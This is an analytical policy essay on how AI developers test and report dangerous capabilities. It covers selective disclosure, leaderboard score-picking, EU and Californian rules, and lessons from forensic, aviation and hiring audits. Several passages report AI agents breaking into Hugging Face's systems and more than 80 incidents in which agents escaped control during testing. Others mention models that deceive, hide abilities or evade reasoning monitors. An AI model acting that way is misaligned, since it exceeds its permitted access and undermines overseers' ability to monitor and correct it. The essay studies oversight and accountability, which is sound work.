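An outside evaluator can find what a developer missed, but its contract may let the developer decide what the public sees. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR had worked under the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

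A redaction that an evaluator describes in this way does little harm. Terms that keep readers from learning that something is missing are more worrying. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement. But each company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its nonpublic information, so readers cannot tell whether other companies began the assessment and withdrew.

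The companies could also redact or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candor is unusual. Still, the developers and METR's wish to work with them again both influenced what readers saw.

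*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar pressures in reviews inside a company. An evaluator might feel pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. Developers that choose when to invite a review may wait until they expect a good result. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators did describe how much the redactions mattered.

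### Selective reporting on a public ranking

These cases do not show how much selective reporting changes a score, because nobody outside the companies has seen the missing results. The best measurements come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from about two million comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same months. They found none from academic laboratories.

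Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best score rose with the number of versions, but the paper reports the increase as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Some of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

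LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, not Arena data, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappeared as new votes came in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

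LMArena is right about the margin of error, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from luck within that margin. The published margins are about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10 if they are 95 percent intervals. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical versions would then score about 20 points too high on average. That is closer to LMArena's estimate than to 100 points. Fresh votes would gradually remove this error, but not the advantage a company gains by choosing a version that happens to suit Arena voters. LMArena considers that choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply avoided the point about picking scores, and that the public could have learned from the hidden scores how well each company was doing.

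The ranking is only an analogy for dangerous capability testing. Companies want high scores in the ranking, so selection makes their models look better than they are, whereas selecting a low score on a hazard test understates the danger. The highest of 27 scores on a hazard test might even be the right one to report, since a determined user will try to get the model's best performance. Chatbot Arena also records every vote, and outsiders could identify private versions by collecting comparisons. Developers run most hazard tests internally, and no third party records how many they run. The study shows that companies will publish selected scores when the rules allow it and a good score is valuable, but not that any company has hidden a dangerous result. Llama 4 is still suggestive, because Meta tested at least 27 versions for a popularity ranking and then published no figures on biological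 or cyber risk.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that, under certain conditions, readers should assume the worst about anything a company leaves out. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes their result, a party that can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything.

Suppose five developers know that their models have a 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all stay silent, readers assume the average, 30 percent. The developers at 10 and 20 percent then publish, because their figures are lower. Readers now know that the silent ones average 40 percent, so the developer at 30 publishes. The remaining two average 45, so the developer at 40 publishes. The last one gains nothing from silence, because everyone can work out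 its figure. Economists call this unraveling, and it would make disclosure rules largely unnecessary.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed why it can fail. A company may have no evidence, and a company with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60 percent chance that the developer ran one of the tests from the example at the start. The developer would publish a clean result but hide a flag. A dangerous model then leads to silence 70 percent of the time, 40 percent because there was no test and 30 percent because the test flagged it. A safe model leads to silence 43 percent of the time. Silence therefore raises the chance of danger only from 30 to 41 percent. If outsiders knew that the developer had run the test, silence could only mean a flag, and the chance would be 81 percent.

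Later work makes silence even harder to interpret. In Wioletta Dziuda's (2011) model, some parties are honest and others are strategic, and the strategic ones have a reason to report some evidence that looks unfavorable so that they pass for honest. A few bad scores in a model report are therefore weak evidence that the developer included all of them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers parties whose cost or benefit from disclosure is unknown to outsiders, and finds that this uncertainty can lead them to disclose bad news systematically. Some developers may gain from a reputation for candor, while others may withhold a result because it would help someone build a weapon, which looks the same from outside as hiding a bad score.

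Readers can learn something from a missing result only if the standard makes known which results exist. The standard must therefore require a list of every test the developer began, including those it stopped or replaced, with the model version, the number of runs and either the result or the reason for withholding it. The list should also show any change to a threshold after testing started, and every outside evaluation that began, even if the developer later withdrew. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause under which a developer could block an evaluator's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. They rightly see this as a serious limit on accountability, but it is better than an undisclosed exit, because readers would know that the evaluator had findings they were not allowed to see.

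Such a list would reveal little that could help an attacker. For example, an entry stating that a developer withheld a biology test result and gave it to a government institute does not name a pathogen. Checking the list requires more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers could share full transcripts of internal tests with evaluators, who could verify the reported results and identify misleading ones. It warns that transcripts can contain hazardous information, and proposes redacting details not central to the results and restricting who sees the riskiest reports.

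A developer that compiles its list of tests after testing can leave some off, just as it can leave them out of the report. A list filed beforehand would be harder to edit, but staff try many prompts and tasks informally before a formal test, and a developer could call a run exploratory after seeing the score. The standard would have to define when a trial becomes a test without reference to the result.

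## What current rules require and where paper is enough

A code of practice in the European Union and laws in California and New York now set the main rules for testing the most advanced AI models. All three rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois, which will also require outside audits.

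The invented company from earlier gave its model one attempt per biology question and no search tool, and left out a second test on which the model beat the biologists. Whether the company broke a rule depends on where it does business and what it had promised.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but leaves open what that means in practice. The Code of Practice fills in the detail. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary but that regulators will assume a company that follows it complies with the Act. Other companies must prove their compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up the longest of the three chapters in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI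 Models*, on safety and security.

An appendix to that chapter addresses weak testing. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimize under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. Suggested measures include more computing time, agent software, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The invented company would break this rule because anyone trying to misuse its model would have a search engine and more than one attempt.

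A less careless company would be harder to catch. "State of the art" does not specify a number of attempts or tokens, and practice changes quickly. A developer that copied AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens could fairly have called it state of the art at the time. A developer acting in bad faith could make the same claim about the least demanding method any competitor has published. For fine-tuning, a developer could argue, as OpenAI did in 2025, that no agreed approach exists.

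The Future of Life Institute compared the requirement with what developers had published about eight models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded flexible token limits in the cybersecurity tests and, in some weapons tests, scoring that counted success in any of five attempts as a pass. Such a comparison can identify a developer that discloses a poor method or none, but not one that uses a good method carelessly.

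Signatories must also send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. According to the law firm BCLP, the report is due before the model goes on the market and must detail how the company identified, analyzed and reduced the risks. Some of the contents are easy to check. For example, the report must describe the system prompts, the standing instructions a provider gives its model. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes comparing the description with system prompts that outsiders have extracted from the products. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for checking a company's elicitation.

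Another appendix requires independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Shallow testing lowers scores, which makes a new model look more like an older, safer one. The exemption could therefore spare a developer the outside check that would have revealed its shallow testing. A developer that starts looking for an evaluator late, or offers poor terms, may also find that nobody qualified is available.

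In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals during a capability test as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. If a model solved 60 of 100 hazardous tasks, failed 20 and refused 20, it would score 80 percent under OpenAI's rule but 60 percent if refusals counted as failures, so the choice of rule would determine whether it exceeded a 70 percent threshold.

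OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. But the Code did not require the company to present it as a judgment call, and another developer could choose the opposite. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and to have each developer state its choice at each one. The Office could then see which companies regularly choose the more lenient option.

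### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It does not prescribe a testing method. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must also review the framework every year, and may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

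Developers must also publish a transparency report on their models, which can be a system card. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says a large developer's report must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework, the steps it took to follow the framework, and the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". A developer that used no outside evaluator can therefore meet that last requirement by reporting that it used none.

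The invented company's case would depend largely on the words "pursuant to". If the company had promised ten attempts per question and a search tool in its framework, one attempt without tools would break the law. If it had promised only "appropriate evaluations of biological capability", the single attempt would probably be enough. The company could defend omitting the second test by classifying it as exploratory work outside the framework.

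The main obstacle to that defense is the ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company that writes "our testing found no sign of dangerous capability" when its staff have seen the second test takes a legal risk. Writing only "the model scored 41 percent on our biology benchmark" is much safer. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest scientists who turn out to be wrong, but it also makes it harder to prove a case against a team that persuaded itself the bad result was a mistake. The ban also gives companies some reason to say less about risk, since they cannot violate it with claims they never make.

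Lawmakers removed risk assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, the public depends on the agency to notice a weak assessment.

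New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher groups it with SB 53 as a law that requires companies to publish and follow safety frameworks but lets them decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. Maheshwari and colleagues add that it requires plans and reports on the risks of internal use. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline does not make capability tests more thorough.

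| Rule | What the developer must do | Could it comply with weak testing? | Could it leave out unfavorable results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, send a Model Report to the AI Office, and appoint independent evaluators unless exempt | Not on a plain reading, but a developer can dispute what counts as state of the art | Possibly, because it largely decides what is relevant, though the AI Office can demand more documents |
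| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, report assessments made under it, and make no materially misleading statement | Yes, if the framework promises nothing better | Yes, for tests outside the framework, unless the omission makes a published statement misleading |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a framework and follow it | Yes, if the framework promises nothing better | Probably, for tests that the framework does not cover |

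### Who can enforce the rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The power to run evaluations is most useful against under-elicitation, because a second team can show that a score was too low even when the developer's paperwork is flawless. This will work only if the Office's testers are at least as good at elicitation as the developer's. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

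In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. New York also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion a year in revenue. At that rate, a company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a penalty this small would do little to raise a developer's effort, even if evidence of a violation were certain to come out. Bad publicity or fear of a stricter law may well deter companies more.

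The state laws may not last. Gallagher notes that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's frameworks

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this rating called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

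OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had explained this in the system card. Based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

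Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards depended on a capability that the company could not measure well. A low score on a proxy test of the company's choosing was enough to remove the duty. The score may have been right, but outsiders had no way to check. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

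In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. The document covers cyber offense, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI described three risk tiers for most of these categories.

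The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra gave a tier in any category or had sections corresponding to the four categories. The Midas Project stressed the missing assessment of loss of control, a danger OpenAI itself had been warning about. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

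In its May document, OpenAI undertook to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is looser than the commitment press accounts described, which was to give every new model a tier in each category, with set safeguards for each tier. OpenAI listed no tiers for harmful manipulation, calling its approach there exploratory. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too, except those on AI self-improvement. OpenAI attached no particular safeguards to any tier. It wrote that it would publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but did not specifically promise to publish the tiers.

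The allegation is therefore weak on harmful manipulation. It is also fairly weak on cyber offense, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and a reader can work out roughly where that rating falls among the newer tiers.

Loss of control is a much harder case for OpenAI. In the May document, OpenAI stated without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of assessments made under their frameworks. If OpenAI made this estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the result should be public, and if it didn't, it departed from its framework. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so citing it does not answer the complaint.

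OpenAI could reply that it published the relevant evidence under other headings. According to Martino Lena, its card for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. The second of the three loss-of-control tiers describes a model that can evade such monitoring. But a model that is harder to monitor has not necessarily reached that tier, and without OpenAI's own rating, readers do not know whether the company thinks Astra has.

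As far as public records show in early December 2026, no court or regulator has ruled on the February or September allegations. The California attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws.

### What the California suit alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office had opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

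The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites a public nuisance provision of the Civil Code and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but it does not cite SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the incident, and learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

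No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

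California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Of the state's claims, this comes closest to alleging selective reporting. The two counts may not use the same definition, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report all of them, because lawmakers narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

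An outsider reading OpenAI's publications could not have known that the larger number existed. An official with a subpoena obtained it, but even the California Attorney General says he has not received a full account. He complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

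The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the maximum would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading assurance. The state also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct.

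Four nonprofits filed a separate suit under the same law in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They seek a court order, citing incidents in which AI models acted without human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### Vague promises and promises that outsiders can check

A law that makes a company follow its own rules gives the company a reason to write rules it can easily meet. Gallagher, who argues the Midas Project's side, predicts that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest". Her main example is Anthropic, whose detailed Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to add safeguards or pause when a model reached a given capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, which defined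 risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. The detailed policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's core commitment to pause.

OpenAI's documents changed in a similar way. The February accusation was possible because the Preparedness Framework tied a particular rating to particular safeguards. OpenAI's May document has no such link, so nobody could make the same accusation under it. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the looser wording, such as writing one document to fit both Californian and European law, but the wording still makes its legally binding framework less exacting than its internal practice.

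Precise commitments can also make testing worse. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a slowdown that competitors would not share. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. A framework that never requires a slowdown removes that pressure, but it also removes much of the reason to test.

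Outsiders have found discrepancies only where a company had written something definite. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could compare the two numbers and judge that excuse, which they could not have done if xAI had promised only to "consider honesty" before release.

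Google's framework used a looser phrase, calling for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. That 53-point increase is hard to call immaterial. Google first said that its existing evaluations covered the update, then added that it had run more safety evaluations.

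SB 53 makes such discrepancies a legal matter. A Brookings article describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that people can evaluate, monitor and enforce. The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's internal records, but it made a specific accusation within about two weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release and got a public answer. Without a written framework, it could only have complained that the system card seemed thin.

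The Midas Project was checking one document against another. OpenAI could have met the complaint by adding a line to the card that placed GPT-6 Astra in the second loss-of-control tier, without running any more tests. That line would have been useful to readers because the company would have had to defend it later. But readers could not have learned from it whether the testing was deep enough to detect a model in the third tier, and nothing in SB 53 requires OpenAI to show that.

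Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, argues that the law is right not to prescribe methods, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best ones. Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write technical standards but thinks the regulated companies shouldn't either. She points to American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods. Either arrangement would stop a developer from choosing an easy standard for itself. It would also need outside experts who know enough about elicitation to write a good standard, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies.

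In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend leaving the methods to developers for now. They argue that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving government bodies the power to verify the results. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives companies' risk reports.

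Even on this favorable view, verification is unfinished. Singer and colleagues write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state still has to make. In its framework, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and sensibly treats a one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it does not commit to a number of attempts, a token budget or a set of tools. It also says only that it "may" seek outside evaluators, whereas the EU Code requires them unless an exemption applies. If California accepts that level of detail, a developer could follow its framework whether it tested a model for an afternoon or for six weeks.

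## What other fields found when they compared paper with practice

Forensic laboratories, employers, aircraft makers, hospitals and scientific journals have worked under rules that prescribe both a procedure and a document. In each field, someone later compared the document with the work behind it. Most of these comparisons are small and none deals with dangerous capabilities, but nobody has yet made similar ones for AI developers.

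### A DNA software standard that weak audits can meet

The closest parallel to AI testing is ASB 018, an American standard for validating software that interprets DNA evidence. Investigators often recover a mixture of several people's DNA from an object such as a shoe. The software compares the mixture with a suspect's profile and calculates a likelihood ratio for the claim that the suspect contributed to it. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it.

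Before using such a program on real cases, a laboratory must run its own validation study to establish which samples the program handles reliably, for instance mixtures of up to four people. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018 in 2020 to govern these studies. Like the AI rules, it is a process-based standard.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, 2026) investigated whether a study could comply with ASB 018 and still defeat the standard's purpose. They took the five reports they could find in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They turned the standard's "shall" statements into questions and chose the reading most generous to the laboratory where the wording was ambiguous. All five reports passed. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and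 factsheet, and found that the reports fell short of them at each of five stages of an audit.

| Stage | Aim of the standard | What laboratories did | What made this possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who runs it | Two gave the software correct information that an analyst would have to estimate | The standard defines the system as software and hardware only |
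| Criteria | Decide in advance what counts as acceptable | Used words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive" | "Predetermined specifications" appear in a definition, not in a requirement |
| Testing | Cover a realistic range of samples, with repetition | Tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, the easiest kind | Laboratories need only "address" accuracy and run "sufficient" studies |
| Judgment | Use failures to set limits on the software's use | Set no limits by type of sample | The standard does not define "limitations" or require laboratories to state them |
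| Reporting | Let outsiders check and reproduce the work | Described samples as "varying" and left out exact results | The duty to help outsiders uses weaker wording than "shall" |

The most serious weakness arose because ASB 018 treats related requirements in isolation. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a mixture, and often gets the number wrong. In New York's 2021 study, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some true contributors. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number when they measured how well it separated contributors from non-contributors, so their results rest on better information than an analyst will have in any court case.

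ASB 018 deals with performance in one requirement and the analyst's inputs in another. Laboratories must "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. Because the requirements are separate, they can do so by entering a wrong number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without finding out how often the mistake leads to a wrong answer.

A requirement to "address" something is just as easy to satisfy. Laboratories must address precision, meaning how much the result varies when the software analyzes the same data again. Maryland tested this with one four-person sample, and New York's 2021 study used eight samples. Palm Beach suggested that its validation of an earlier version and its other experiments were enough. Because the standard sets no minimum for "sufficient" studies, Jin and colleagues accepted any set of at least two samples.

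Without criteria set in advance, a laboratory can call almost any result expected. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". An earlier New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". New York also wrote that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but did not test whether they would.

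The missing limits matter in court. At least two federal courts excluded results from this kind of software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated, and a judge can enforce such a limit only if the laboratory has set one. In 2023, by contrast, a federal court in Pennsylvania counted a program's compliance with published standards, including those of the ASB, in favor of admitting its results. Edelman found similar deference in employment cases.

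Jin and colleagues read the standard generously to see what it allows, so an accreditor who interpreted it more strictly might not pass all five reports. Three of the reports predate the standard and only Maryland's claims to comply with it, so the study cannot show that ASB 018 made validation worse. It does suggest that laboratories could comply without changing much. The sample is also narrow, since all five reports concern STRmix and Jin and colleagues expected about 100 to exist. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. But anyone can compare the quoted requirements with the quoted reports, and the weaknesses in the wording do not depend on how many laboratories exploit them.

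They make three recommendations. Standards bodies should write down in detail what they want from each stage of an audit, and check the draft standard against that list. The standard should say who must do each task, what the minimum is, and which preliminary steps the later ones depend on. For example, ASB 018 requires samples that represent a laboratory's intended casework, but never requires the laboratory to state what casework it intends to do. Finally, people who will not have to comply, such as defense attorneys, should help write the standard, because those who will have to comply tend to want flexibility.

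The last recommendation qualifies the common advice to fit standards to existing practice so that organizations will adopt them. A capability testing standard that every AI company finds easy to adopt may require nothing new.

### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

People who already believe a system works naturally treat its errors as expected. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, describes a fatal example. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

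Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented its part as complete although it had left roughly 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. He concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

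An inquiry into one crash cannot show how many other safety cases are equally weak. But the Nimrod had a structured safety argument and an outside adviser, both of which people now propose for AI. Neither helped when nobody expected to find a problem. An AI company that has released several models without a catastrophe could easily assume that the next one is safe too.

### Audits that employers did not post

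New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must pay for an independent audit of the tools every year, post the results, and notify applicants.

The audits report impact ratios. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with any ratio.

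For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in the fall of 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After the researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its decisions. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result.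 Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only months after the law took effect. The search would also have missed notices that employers send directly to applicants. By November 2024, the number of known public audits had risen to 116, still few for a city of New York's size. A missing audit would be hard to interpret in any sample, because the difficulty comes from the law itself.

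Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had said in interviews for a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began searching, and did not explain why when Wright and colleagues asked.

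This is some evidence that employers withheld bad results, but the comparison is loose. The auditors were talking about tools, and each report contains about 30 ratios, so the nine low ratios could come from several different tools. Wright and colleagues do not claim to have proved selective posting, though they consider their data fully consistent with it.

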